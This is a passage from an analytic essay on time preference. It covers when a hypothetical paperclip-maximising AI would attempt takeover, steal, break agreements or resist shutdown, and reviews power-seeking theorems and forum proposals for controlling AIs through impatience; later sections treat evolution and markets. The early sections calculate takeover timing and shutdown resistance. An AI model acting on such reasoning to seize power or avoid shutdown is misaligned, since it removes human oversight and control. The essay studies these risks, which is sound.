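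One forum writer pointed out that an AI system waiting for a better moment to take over may also lose its chance, because its makers are still training it and could change it. It might therefore make its attempt while it is weaker than people expect. Impatience also leads to earlier attempts. Suppose the chance of success rises from zero by one percentage point a year, and the prize is so large that wages hardly matter. Under the waiting rule, the agent acts after 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 2 per cent it acts after 50 years with a 50 per cent chance of success, and at 10 per cent it acts after ten years with a 10 per cent chance. Humans facing a single agent might well prefer the more impatient one. But if seven agents with a 10 per cent discount rate made independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be just over half.

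Impatient agents are also more willing to steal. If an agent would lose its job for stealing, it steals whenever the haul is worth more than 1/r years' output, where r is its discount rate. That threshold is 100 years' output at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only five years' at 20 per cent. For the same reason, impatient agents are more willing to accept slow damage. Suppose a new process makes 5 per cent more clips a year but is certain to destroy the factory in 50 years. An agent adopts it if its discount rate is above about 6 per cent.

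### Options and power

These calculations require knowing the agent's goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what can be proved about agents whose goals are unknown. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward per visit, and follows the policy with the highest total discounted reward. The paper defines a state's power, roughly, as how well the agent can do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can't leave it. A state from which the agent can choose between two others and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

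Their first result, which holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1, is that most reward functions favour keeping options open, in the following sense. Suppose the futures open to the agent after action A include a copy of all those open after action B, with only the names of the states changed, and no third action leads to any of these futures. If any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour A as favour B.

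The copy must also match in timing, and Turner and colleagues admit that such exact symmetries are hard to find. If the extra options take longer to reach, the discount rate matters again. Suppose an agent can switch itself off immediately or travel to whichever of nine other states it likes best, earning nothing on the way. All ten states have random rewards between 0 and 1. Without discounting, switching off is the best choice in 10 per cent of cases. If discounting halves the weight of everything after the journey, that rises to 55 per cent.

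The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that don't discount at all and care only about their average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids ending up permanently in any given state. Being switched off is one such state, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies immediately is left with one final screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 would gather resources at the expense of others. They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one small environment, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

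In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that any of this supports fears of a takeover. He points out that an agent could seek power in this sense to help people or save whales. To predict a catastrophe, one must also show that the agent would want enough power to disempower humanity and would accept the harm involved. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

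Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more crimes he could commit against her than ways he could help her, but this doesn't mean that he nearly became a criminal. To find out which values an agent is likely to have, we need to know how it learned them, and the theorem leaves this out.

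Krakovna and Kramar (2023) had already tried to supply part of this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. They show that its goal could be changed to one that avoids shutdown without affecting any of the rewards it received in training. The training record therefore can't rule out such a goal, but they don't show how likely training is to produce it. Turner (2022) extended the theorems to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making, and has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about aligning AI.

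We know a paperclip maximiser's goal, so this counting is unnecessary. The agent wouldn't go to Dreamland, however large it was, because there are no paperclips there. For an agent that makes c paperclips a year and discounts at rate r, staying switched on is worth c/r. It would therefore give up as much as 100 years' output to avoid shutdown at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only about ten months' output at 115 per cent. Even an impatient agent resists if resisting takes little output, since shutdown stops its production immediately.

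Philosophers working without Turner's model also find that the agent's goals and opportunities matter. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, which would count against a one-in-ten gamble. But a paperclip maximiser will take the gamble if the prize is large enough. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He expects power-seeking to be easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The millionfold prize is such a case, and it is also the one where ordinary impatience deters the agent least.

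### Keeping agreements

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of an agreement that each side could gain by breaking. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, each gets R = 3 clips if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T = 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

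If the game repeats for ever, the agents can agree to cooperate until one of them defects and to defect in every round after that. Let d be the discount factor for one round. An agent that keeps the agreement gets R/(1 − d) in total. If it breaks the agreement now, it gets T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that gives the next round less than half the weight of the present one will defect. Milder punishments require more patience. Under tit for tat, where each agent copies the other's previous move, the discount factor has to be at least 2/3.

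The corresponding yearly discount rate depends on how long a round lasts. With yearly rounds, a discount factor of 0.5 is a discount rate of 69 per cent, and most agents are patient enough to cooperate. If it takes ten years to discover and punish a betrayal, the highest rate at which the agent cooperates is about 7 per cent. That is also the lowest rate that deters an agent from the ten-year plot with the twentyfold prize. An agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent therefore won't plot for that prize, but it will break any agreement with these payoffs if the punishment is ten years away.

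| Discount rate per year | Longest preparation it accepts for a one-in-ten chance of a millionfold income | Smallest haul for which it would lose its job | Longest round at which it still cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,151 years | 100 years' output | 69 years |
| 5% | 230 years | 20 years' output | 14 years |
| 20% | 58 years | 5 years' output | 3.5 years |
| 115% | 10 years | 10 months' output | 7 months |

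An impatient agent therefore has less reason to pursue long plans or keep agreements. People dealing with it can partly offset this by inspecting its work often and rewarding it in small instalments, which shortens each round.

Patience alone doesn't ensure cooperation. Two patient agents that expect each other to defect will both keep defecting. The threat of punishment works only if the betrayed partner can still carry it out. If a defector gets its 5 clips and also disarms its partner, so that it can take 4 clips in every later round, it does better by defecting at any discount factor. A patient agent may therefore keep its agreements for many years and break them once its partner can no longer retaliate.

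### Governing machines by trade

A forum user called Perplexed proposed giving machines high discount rates so that people could govern them by trade. Another participant had warned him that agents with lower discount rates than his would determine almost the whole future, since patient agents tend to accumulate wealth. Perplexed agreed and saw this as a reason to build impatience into any AI. He thought market incentives would do little to control very patient machines.

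Tyler, who had doubted that paperclip maximisers would last in the wild, thought trade was the wrong way to control a machine. He said it would soon have all the chips, leaving humans nothing to bargain with. Perplexed replied that an impatient machine would spend its chips on things it enjoyed, because agents with high discount rates have little interest in investing. This is plausible as an account of saving, and Tyler didn't dispute it. He objected that the machine might be more powerful than its owners, and would then probably get its way whatever its discount rate. He would rather program it to want what humans want.

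Perplexed answered that human desires change, and that programming a machine and then letting it run unattended isn't control. He wanted machines to care about something that only humans could give them, even if it was just a pat on the head. He thought they should discount these pats steeply, so that they wouldn't annoy people now to earn more pats later. Tyler said he had never suggested leaving the machine unattended, since people could reprogram it or build it to follow instructions. On rewards and punishments, he said that a superintelligence that people hit with a stick would probably soon find a way to take the stick away.

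They also disagreed about how a machine should discount human welfare. Perplexed thought it should use the same rate as humans. He or she reasoned that a machine that cared only about people's present welfare could threaten them with a terrible future without giving up anything it valued, and that a machine much more patient than people could threaten to make them wait. Tyler replied that a machine that wants for people whatever they want for themselves needs no discount rate of its own.

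The serve-or-seize model suggests that each man was right about a different kind of machine. If seizing power would take ten years and bring only a modest gain, a steep discount rate keeps the machine trading, and its owners can hold it to its bargains by paying on delivery. If the machine is certain to seize power within five weeks and would multiply its income a millionfold, only a discount rate above about 14,000 per cent a year would deter it. Perplexed may have had the first kind in mind, because he asked why Tyler kept writing about "the machine" instead of "machines". A machine with many rivals of similar strength is less likely to be able to take everything quickly.

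### A short half-life

Another forum user proposed making an agent so impatient that it would pass up even a huge reward if the reward were too far off. He measured impatience by the half-life of utility, the delay after which a result counts half as much. Designers would give a prototype a very short half-life, test it, and lengthen the half-life as they grew more confident that it was safe. He imagined a paperclip maximiser that could start a plan to take over the world with a ten-minute phone call. Because the plan would take half a year to produce octillions of clips, the machine would keep making paperclips in the ordinary way.

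He estimated how short the half-life would have to be. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. He multiplied this by about a hundred to account for the value of being left undisturbed, which put the value of taking over the world at about 10³⁰, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰. Since each half-life of delay halves that value, the agent wouldn't start a takeover that needed more than 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one second, it would ignore any takeover plan that took longer than 100 seconds.

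The phone call is a poor example because the agent gives up so little to make it. One reader objected that if an agent gives up nothing by starting a long plan, it will start the plan anyway. The discount rate cancels in this case, so a machine that could make the call without slowing its production would have no reason not to.

The same reader pointed out that a series of short plans can be dangerous too. If the quickest way to make clips also increases the agent's power, both can grow exponentially even though the agent never looks more than a few minutes ahead. The proposal is safer if the agent can use its power either to make clips or to gain more power, but not both at once, and if its power grows at a rate below the discount rate. By the waiting rule, it then makes clips immediately.

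The estimate of 100 half-lives also depends on a limit to how much the agent can gain. An agent that sees a one-in-a-million chance of creating a universe with unimaginably many paperclips may pursue it despite the discounting. The reader suggested building the agent to regard such outcomes as impossible and to stop caring after ten paperclips, and penalising it for large effects on the world. He thought people could probably make such an agent fairly safe, but asked what they would learn by switching it on if they already understood it well enough to know that.

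An exponential discounter has no motive to remove its own discounting, though other commenters wondered whether the agent would. A more immediate problem is that the agent ignores later harm. One commenter imagined it throwing a brick because it wanted to, without caring that the brick would hit somebody in the face two seconds later.

Shortening an agent's half-life also rules out useful work before it rules out a takeover. If the agent must stop producing while it prepares, it will accept at most one half-life of preparation for each doubling of its present income that it expects. It will therefore give up at most one half-life of production to double its output, but up to 100 to take over the world. If its owners want it to close a factory for a year to install machines that will double output, they must give it a half-life of at least a year. With a one-year half-life, it will accept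 up to a century of preparation for taking over the world.

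## Which discount rates natural selection favours in models of reproduction

If patience is heritable, natural selection acts on the discount rates of animals and people, whereas a designer can give a machine any discount rate. In the simplest models developed by biologists and economists, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate.

### Births now and births later

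*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) derives this result for a large population in which individuals can reproduce at several ages. In each time step, the average number of offspring an individual has depends on its age. Then everyone, newborns included, has the same chance of surviving to the next step. Offspring inherit a schedule of births, the average number of offspring at each age, which defines their type. Once the mix of ages settles down, each type multiplies by a constant factor in every step. The type with the highest factor takes over, because its lead over the others grows without limit.

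Selection can favour a type that breeds early over one that leaves more offspring per head. In a hypothetical species, half of all individuals die each season. Early breeders have three offspring at age one and none afterwards, while late breeders have eight at age two. A newborn early breeder has a one-in-two chance of reaching age one, so it leaves 1.5 offspring on average. A newborn late breeder has a one-in-four chance of reaching age two, so it leaves two. But the late breeders take two seasons to double, and in that time the early breeders multiply by 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). After 20 seasons, the early breeders have multiplied by about 3,300 and the late breeders by about 1,000. Late breeders would need nine offspring each to keep up.

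The general rule uses the growth factor φ and the chance of survival S, both for one step. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the births at each age, the growth factor solves

1 = x₁/Φ + x₂/Φ² + x₃/Φ³ + …, where Φ = φ/S

Each step of delay divides the weight of a birth by Φ. A mutant that gives up one birth and gains Φ births a step later grows exactly as fast as the original type, so selection neither spreads nor removes it. For the early breeders, Φ = φ/S = 1.5/0.5 = 3, so three births at age one are worth nine at age two. The discount rate is ln Φ = ln φ − ln S, which is the growth rate, ln φ, plus the death rate, −ln S.

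If a population grows by 1 per cent a year and mortality is 2 per cent a year, natural selection favours a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A parent who delays a birth by ten years must have about 35 per cent more births to make up for the delay, since e^0.3 is 1.35. Part of this increase offsets the risk of dying first. Of 100 parents who wait, about 18 die within the ten years, so the survivors need 22 per cent more births to make up for those deaths. The rest offsets population growth, because the population is 10.5 per cent larger by then and each birth makes up a smaller share of it.

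A more dangerous world doesn't necessarily favour impatience in this model. If mortality rises from 2 to 3 per cent for everyone and birth schedules stay the same, growth falls from 1 per cent to zero, so the discount rate, which is the sum of the two, is still 3 per cent. Danger that affects only part of a population would raise the discount rate for that part, because it hardly changes the growth of the whole. Robson and Samuelson mention that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tend to have children earlier, as one would expect if local danger raised their discount rates.

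Tannira and Bettencourt apply their waiting rule to the age of maturity. An organism should delay breeding as long as its fertility rises with age faster than the rates of population growth and juvenile mortality combined. They also find the age at which a given percentage increase in fertility would add most to population growth. For a human-like pattern of births and deaths, that age is about 26.4 years, slightly before fertility peaks at 27.2.

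Selection can give organisms tastes for food, shelter and status that lead to roughly the right trade-offs, so they don't have to do these sums. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why selection would work through such tastes instead of making individuals track how many offspring they get. In their example, the better of two options yields two offspring with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise one, and the worse option has these odds reversed. An individual that tries each once and keeps whichever yielded more, tossing a coin after a tie, ends up with the worse option a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better option avoids this mistake because it draws on the experience of many generations.

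### Risks that strike everyone at once

In the models so far, individuals live or die independently, so in a large population luck averages out. But droughts, epidemics and hard winters affect everybody in the same year. Suppose a type doubles in number in good years and halves in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. If members have good and bad years independently, about half have a good year each year, so the population grows by the average factor of 1.25 and after 20 years is about 87 times its original size. If all members have the same good and bad years, the population is back at its original size after ten of each.

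Under shared risk, long-run growth follows the geometric mean of the yearly factors, which here is the square root of 2 × 0.5, or 1. The average over all possible histories is still an 87-fold increase, but most of that comes from a few histories with unusually many good years. Almost every population that lasts long enough will have no growth on average.

Robson and Samuelson show that, when survival rates vary independently from year to year, shared risk can't raise the long-run growth rate and usually lowers it. But a winter that kills the same fraction at every age doesn't change how a birth at 20 compares with a birth at 30, so the favoured discount rate is the same as if survival were average every year. When shared risk lowers growth, the discount rate therefore exceeds the sum of actual growth and average mortality.

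Suppose, for example, that 2 per cent of people die in an ordinary year, and that in one year per century, on average, a disaster leaves a tenth of the usual number of survivors. If the population has no long-run growth, it must grow by about 2.3 per cent a year between disasters. Selection then favours a discount rate of 4.3 per cent, the sum of growth and mortality in an ordinary year. Adding long-run growth, which is zero, to average yearly mortality would give only about 2.9 per cent.

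Human prehistory may have followed a saw-tooth pattern, with long stretches of growth and occasional sudden crashes. The anthropologists Gurven and Kaplan suggested this as one explanation for how present-day hunter-gatherer groups can often grow by more than 2 per cent a year when the human population hardly grew over most of the past two million years. Anyone who studies a group today would probably find it in one of the long stretches of growth.

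Part of the contrast between shared and individual risk comes from counting in yearly steps. Heller and Robson (2021) describe a result by Robatto and Szentes that the two kinds of risk have the same effect if births and deaths happen continuously and fertility and mortality don't depend on age. In the doubling example, individual luck produced growth only because the lucky members stayed lucky for a whole year. If everyone drew again each second, no lucky streak would last long enough to compound, and growth would be close to zero under both kinds of risk. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find that under some conditions, shared risk to fertility raises growth when it affects young parents but lowers it when it affects old ones.

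The discount rate may also vary with age if bad years hit some ages harder than others. In the case Robson and Samuelson find most plausible, the rate falls as the individual gets older. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but the individual doesn't reverse its plans, because the rate depends on its age and not on the delay. The rate can instead rise with age if the shocks affect only newborns, and affect them differently depending on the parent's age.

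### Rogers's 2 per cent

An earlier model, in Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), gave a specific discount rate for humans. It assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation that changed them could spread. It allowed for sexual reproduction and for saving on behalf of relatives. For example, a woman of 50 can't have more children by saving, but her savings may help her daughter have more.

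The discount rate comes from comparing a mother with her daughter at the same age. A mother of 30 with a newborn daughter can use some resources now or save them for her daughter to use at 30. At 30, each has the same reproductive life ahead of her, so the resources are equally useful to both. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. If the population isn't growing, saving breaks even for the gene when the resources double in a generation. The discount rate is therefore ln 2, or 0.693, per generation, which is 2.3 per cent a year if a generation lasts 30 years. Rogers put it at about 2 per cent and concluded that the long-term real interest rate should be about the same.

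Robson and Szentes (2008), in a reply also called *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept his general approach but reject his discount rate. One problem is that mothers have daughters at different ages. If a mother is 20 when her daughter is born, her savings have 20 years to double before the daughter reaches the same age, which requires an interest rate of 3.5 per cent a year. A mother of 30 needs only 2.3 per cent. At 3 per cent, saving is worthwhile for the older mother but not for the younger one. No single rate makes both break even, so the break-even condition doesn't determine the rate.

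An example is a model of imaginary creatures that live for up to three years and have an income only at age two. Mothers save for their newborn daughters, but the daughters use the savings at age one, when they are younger than their mothers were when they saved. Saving for a daughter to use when she reaches her mother's present age is worthwhile only if returns are high. The trade-off between present and future resources then depends on kinship, population growth and how much food improves survival at each age.

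Robson and Szentes also object to how Rogers values a child. He uses a formula from the statistician R. A. Fisher that counts a person's expected future births and discounts them for population growth. This works if all newborns are alike, but a child whose mother has saved for her is better off than her siblings. In their example, parents who followed Rogers's formula would save too little. Rogers also leaves out the chance that a daughter dies before she gets the money. The true figure could still be near 2 per cent, but his argument doesn't show that it is.

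### Discounting over a lifetime

Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, ask how much an organism should value food at different ages. The organism can use the energy from food to produce offspring, stay alive, grow or feed relatives. The best plan can be to grow first and breed only after growth stops. Most mammals, birds and insects roughly follow this pattern, and in humans the two stages overlap only briefly, in adolescence.

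While an organism is growing, neither mortality nor population growth directly affects its discount rate. Whether a girl gets food at five or at eight, she must survive the same dangers to reach adulthood before she can have children. But food at five lets her grow sooner, and a bigger body can gather more food, so the gain compounds like interest. This return is high just after birth and falls as she approaches her adult size.

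In adulthood, the discount rate is the sum of mortality, population growth and the yearly rise in the energy cost of a birth. With mortality of 1 per cent, no population growth and a cost that rises by 3 per cent a year, an adult should discount at 4 per cent. Mortality and the cost of a birth both rise later in life, so the discount rate over a whole life is U-shaped, with its lowest point at maturity or somewhat after it. Rogers had predicted that young adults discount more steeply than their elders. Tannira and Bettencourt cite a meta-analysis of human studies that found a U shape, which fits Chu and colleagues' prediction better than Rogers's, though other causes could produce the same curve.

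The young would gain by borrowing food from their elders, but repayment could never evolve, because borrowers who returned the food would leave fewer descendants. A tendency to give food to the young can evolve if their extra growth leads to more births later than the adults lose by giving up the food. If adults gave until further gifts brought no more benefit, everybody would discount at the population growth rate, which is typically zero over the long run. Chu and colleagues expect gifts to stop short of this, because fathers may doubt that a child is theirs and parents' investment in a dependent child may be lost if the parents die. Gifts of food therefore flatten the U without removing it.

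### Predicted and measured rates

In these models, selection favours discount rates of a few per cent a year. Gurven and Kaplan put ancestral mortality between 1 per cent a year for ten-year-olds and 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds, with population growth close to zero. People are usually much less patient than the models predict, and Robson and Samuelson cite estimates by Lawrance as high as 12 to 20 per cent. At 4 per cent, a reward ten years away must be about one and a half times as large as an immediate one to be worth waiting for. At 12 per cent it must be 3.3 times as large, and at 20 per cent 7.4 times.

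Other surveys show a wider gap between discount rates and the risk of death. *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) cites data from 53 countries in which people discounted rewards by 46 per cent over a year, although the average yearly risk of death was only 0.148 per cent.

Pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to take a small amount of food immediately over a larger amount later, even when waiting would give them more food overall. Tannira and Bettencourt report that discount rates in both humans and animals are ten to a hundred times higher than mortality alone would predict. Many animal studies use delays of seconds or minutes, over which hardly any animal dies. If a pigeon valued one pellet now as much as two in a minute only because of danger, it would have to expect to lose half of all delayed rewards every minute.

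Shared disasters can explain only part of the gap between human discount rates and long-run growth plus mortality. If disasters strike all ages equally, selection favours a discount rate equal to growth plus mortality in a year without a disaster. With growth of 2 per cent and mortality of 1 to 4 per cent, that is 3 to 6 per cent. To reach 12 per cent with mortality of 2 per cent, the population would have to grow by 10 per cent a year between disasters, doubling every seven years. Robson and Samuelson write that with enough shared risk in the ancestral environment there is "no puzzle" in discount rates above long-run growth plus mortality, but Robson and Robalino claim only that the theory can account for "moderate modern observations".

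Mell and colleagues propose that people lose something by waiting even when the reward is certain to arrive. Someone who gets a resource now can use it to build up "capital", which includes the body as well as shelter, tools and other possessions. It makes them safer or more productive in the meantime. For a person sleeping on the street, the rent for a room is worth far more today than in eight months. If each addition to capital helps less than the one before, those who have least should be the most impatient, and people should become more patient as they accumulate more.

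This explanation works best for people who still have a lot to gain from building up capital. In the simplest version of the model, with constant mortality, an individual grows until the return on further growth falls to the mortality rate, then puts everything into reproduction. After that it discounts only for mortality, so the gap reappears for adults. Investing in a house or a trade can keep yielding returns for much longer than bodily growth does, so adult humans may still have high returns, but the model doesn't show that these are large enough to close the gap.

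Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) argue that mortality is only one of several causes of discounting and that their effects add up. Uncertainty about how fast a reward will grow also makes a risk-averse agent less willing to wait. In their model, with a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly volatility of 30 per cent, this uncertainty has the same effect as cutting the reward's growth rate by nine percentage points. People close to subsistence can hardly reduce their consumption, so they appear to have a very high discount rate even if their pure time preference is the same as everyone else's. Food spoils, which makes waiting for it less attractive than waiting for money.

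Something other than discounting may explain some of the gap. An animal in the wild that takes a quick meal can then look for the next one, so a rule of taking quick rewards may work well there even if it works badly in a laboratory. Survey questions are often about money, whereas Robson and Samuelson's formula is about births, and the discount rates for the two can differ when money brings a return or the person badly needs it now. To find out how much each cause contributes, experimenters would have to separately vary the growth of the reward and the risk of losing it.

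### Copies and clips

These models don't give an agent a reason to value paperclips. Selection favours a discount rate that includes population growth because selection depends on shares of the population, and a later birth is a smaller share of a larger population. A paperclip maximiser values the number of clips rather than its share of them, so population growth gives it no reason to value later clips less, and mortality matters to it only as a risk to making clips.

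If the agent reproduces, though, it may discount its copies at the same rate. A copy made today can soon make more copies, so an agent that wants as many clips as possible in the distant future will want its numbers to grow quickly first. In a population with 1 per cent growth and 2 per cent mortality, it would delay copying itself for ten years only if the delay produced at least 35 per cent more copies. Someone who inferred its discount rate from this choice would get 3 per cent a year, although its pure time preference for clips was zero.

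Making clips early slows a lineage's growth. Suppose some of the early breeders used a tenth of their breeding resources to make clips, and so had 2.7 offspring each instead of three. They would multiply by 1.35 each season instead of 1.5, and after 20 seasons a group that began at the same size as the others would be only 12 per cent as large. Making clips after the last birth wouldn't slow growth, because in Robson and Samuelson's model life after reproduction has no effect on it. But selection wouldn't preserve this habit either, because a mutant that lost its later life, and the clips it would have made then, in exchange for even a tiny increase in births would spread.

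## Which agents keep their wealth in models of markets

An agent can increase its share of wealth without reproducing, by saving more than its rivals do. In the simplest models of markets, the most patient agent ends up with all the capital, whatever it wants the capital for.

### Ramsey's conjecture

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate. He supposed that a finite income is enough for the highest possible enjoyment, which he called bliss, and that nobody can live on less than a subsistence income. The interest rate is what one more unit of capital adds to yearly output. Families save if their discount rate is below the interest rate, and spend more than they earn if it is above. Ramsey concluded that the economy can settle down only when society has divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying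 bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

His argument describes a settled state without showing that an economy would reach it. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) added a ban on borrowing and proved that there is exactly one such state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that without this ban, if impatient households can borrow freely against future wages, their consumption falls to zero after a finite time.

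Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that an economy with Becker's ban on borrowing always approaches this state, and that the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards. Suppose the interest rate has settled at the most patient household's discount rate of 1 per cent. Another household has a discount rate of 3 per cent, and its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its consumption. Its best plan is to reduce its consumption by 2 per cent a year. If it starts by consuming twice its wage, after 35 years it consumes only its wage and has spent all its capital.

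The proof works only if time is continuous. When households make decisions once per period, economists have found examples in which capital rises and falls in cycles or moves chaotically. In one example, the most patient household runs out of capital again and again. For such economies, under standard assumptions, economists have proved only that every household except the most patient one keeps returning to zero capital, though it may own some in between.

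### How fast the gap grows

Suppose an agent makes paperclips from a fortune that earns interest at rate i. It discounts the future at rate r, and its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its output, so doubling output halves the value of an extra clip. Steel it saves grows at rate i, while the weight it gives the resulting clips falls at rate r. The agent can improve its plan by moving clips between dates unless its output grows at rate i − r. At that growth rate, the value of an extra clip falls just fast enough to cancel the gain from waiting.

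If the agent uses up a constant share m of its fortune each year, its fortune and its output both grow at i − m. The best share is therefore m = r, which matches the fixed share in Tannira and Bettencourt's model. For two such agents that start with equal fortunes,

ratio of fortunes = e^((r₂ − r₁)t)

With discount rates of 1 and 3 per cent, the ratio of the patient agent's wealth to the impatient agent's is 2 to 1 after 35 years and 100 to 1 after about 230 years. The interest rate cancels out of this ratio, so it affects only how rich they both become. At 5 per cent interest, the impatient agent's wealth grows 100-fold in those 230 years and the patient agent's grows 10,000-fold. At 2 per cent, the impatient agent's wealth falls to a tenth of its original value and the patient agent's grows tenfold.

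If these two agents own the whole economy and total output is fixed, one can consume more only if the other consumes less. The interest rate must then equal the average of their discount rates, weighted by how much each consumes. It starts at 2.5 per cent, because the impatient agent consumes three-quarters of the output. By the time the patient agent is 100 times as wealthy as the other, it has fallen to about 1.06 per cent, close to the patient agent's discount rate.

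### Patience and accuracy

When the future is uncertain, agents can also lose money by making bad bets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that if markets are complete, an agent's discount factor and beliefs entirely determine whether it survives, meaning that its consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. Markets are complete if, for every event that could happen, agents can buy a claim that pays out only if that event happens.

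A survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), gives a formula for the case in which the odds are the same every year and each year's outcome is independent of the others:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

belief error = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the agent's estimates. The error is zero if all the estimates are correct. Every agent whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes with probability 1. Because the logarithm of the discount factor is minus the discount rate, a belief error of 0.02 lowers an agent's index as much as adding two percentage points to its discount rate.

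Suppose the uncertain event is the yearly toss of a fair coin.

| Discount factor | Estimated chance of heads | Belief error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 0 | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |
| 0.99 | 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |

The accurate agent with a discount factor of 0.98 outlasts the more patient agent that thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. If the more patient agent instead put the chance at 55 per cent, it would outlast the accurate agent, and the market's prices would eventually reflect its mistaken belief because nobody with enough money to correct them would be left.

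If satisfaction is logarithmic, each agent saves a share of its wealth equal to its discount factor and divides the savings between heads and tails in proportion to its estimates. For the accurate agent and the one that expects 60 per cent heads, each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate agent's wealth to the other's by (0.98 × 0.5)/(0.99 × 0.6), or 0.825, and each tail multiplies it by 1.237. One head and one tail together raise the ratio by about 2 per cent, or 1 per cent a year. At that pace the ratio takes about 450 years to reach 100 to 1. Luck matters so much that, even after 450 years, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the mistaken agent is richer.

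An agent can vanish even if it shares the highest index with others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, showed that this happens when there are at least four possible outcomes and the agent's beliefs lie in the middle of its rivals' beliefs. Whichever outcomes happen to come up more often than expected, some rival has bet on them more heavily than the agent has.

### A paperclip maximiser in the market

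Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that profits determine which firms survive, whatever reasoning or motive produced them. Blume and Easley (2007), who quote him in their encyclopaedia article *Market Competition and Selection*, use a survival index that does not depend on what an agent does with the goods it buys. A paperclip maximiser that was more patient than its rivals and at least as accurate in its beliefs would therefore survive in the market they model and eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

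This holds for a paperclip maximiser that values each extra clip less than the one before. Blume and Easley assume diminishing value of this kind, and also that an agent with almost nothing would give up practically anything for a little more. But Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser values every clip equally. It also doesn't discount the future, whereas Blume and Easley's theorem requires every discount factor to be below 1.

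A paperclip maximiser that values every clip equally can survive in a closed economy. Suppose it has a discount rate of 1 per cent and a rival with logarithmic satisfaction has a rate of 3 per cent. Each starts out owning half of a fixed yearly output, and there is no risk. The interest rate is 3 per cent at first, so the maximiser lends its rival everything it earns and makes no clips for 23 years. Then the interest rate drops to 1 per cent and the maximiser starts making clips, while the rival's consumption shrinks by 2 per cent a year towards zero. The maximiser eventually stops waiting because its savings can't keep growing faster than its discount rate when total output is fixed. If it didn't discount at all, it would keep lending as long as the interest rate was positive.

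In a growing economy, an agent can even benefit from valuing each extra clip almost as much as the last. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year. An agent with logarithmic satisfaction and a discount rate of 1 per cent needs an interest rate of 3 per cent before it will let its consumption grow as fast as the economy, because extra clips will be worth less to it when it is richer. This reason to consume early barely applies to an agent that values clips almost in proportion to their number. With a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, such an agent needs only slightly more than 2.5 per cent interest, so it eventually outgrows the more patient agent. In their survey, Blume and Easley add a term to the survival index to allow for this. They find that the advantage reverses if total output shrinks.

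The same indifference to how many clips it already has can ruin an agent that faces fixed odds. Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and a correct bet returns twice the stake. The paperclip maximiser bets everything on heads at every toss because this gives the highest expected number of clips. After ten tosses its expected wealth is about six times its starting wealth, but it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having anything left. An agent whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth bets 60 per cent of that wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails, and its wealth grows by about 2 per cent per toss in the long run. The paperclip maximiser is safer in a closed market, because large bets move the odds against it and it can't win more than its rivals own.

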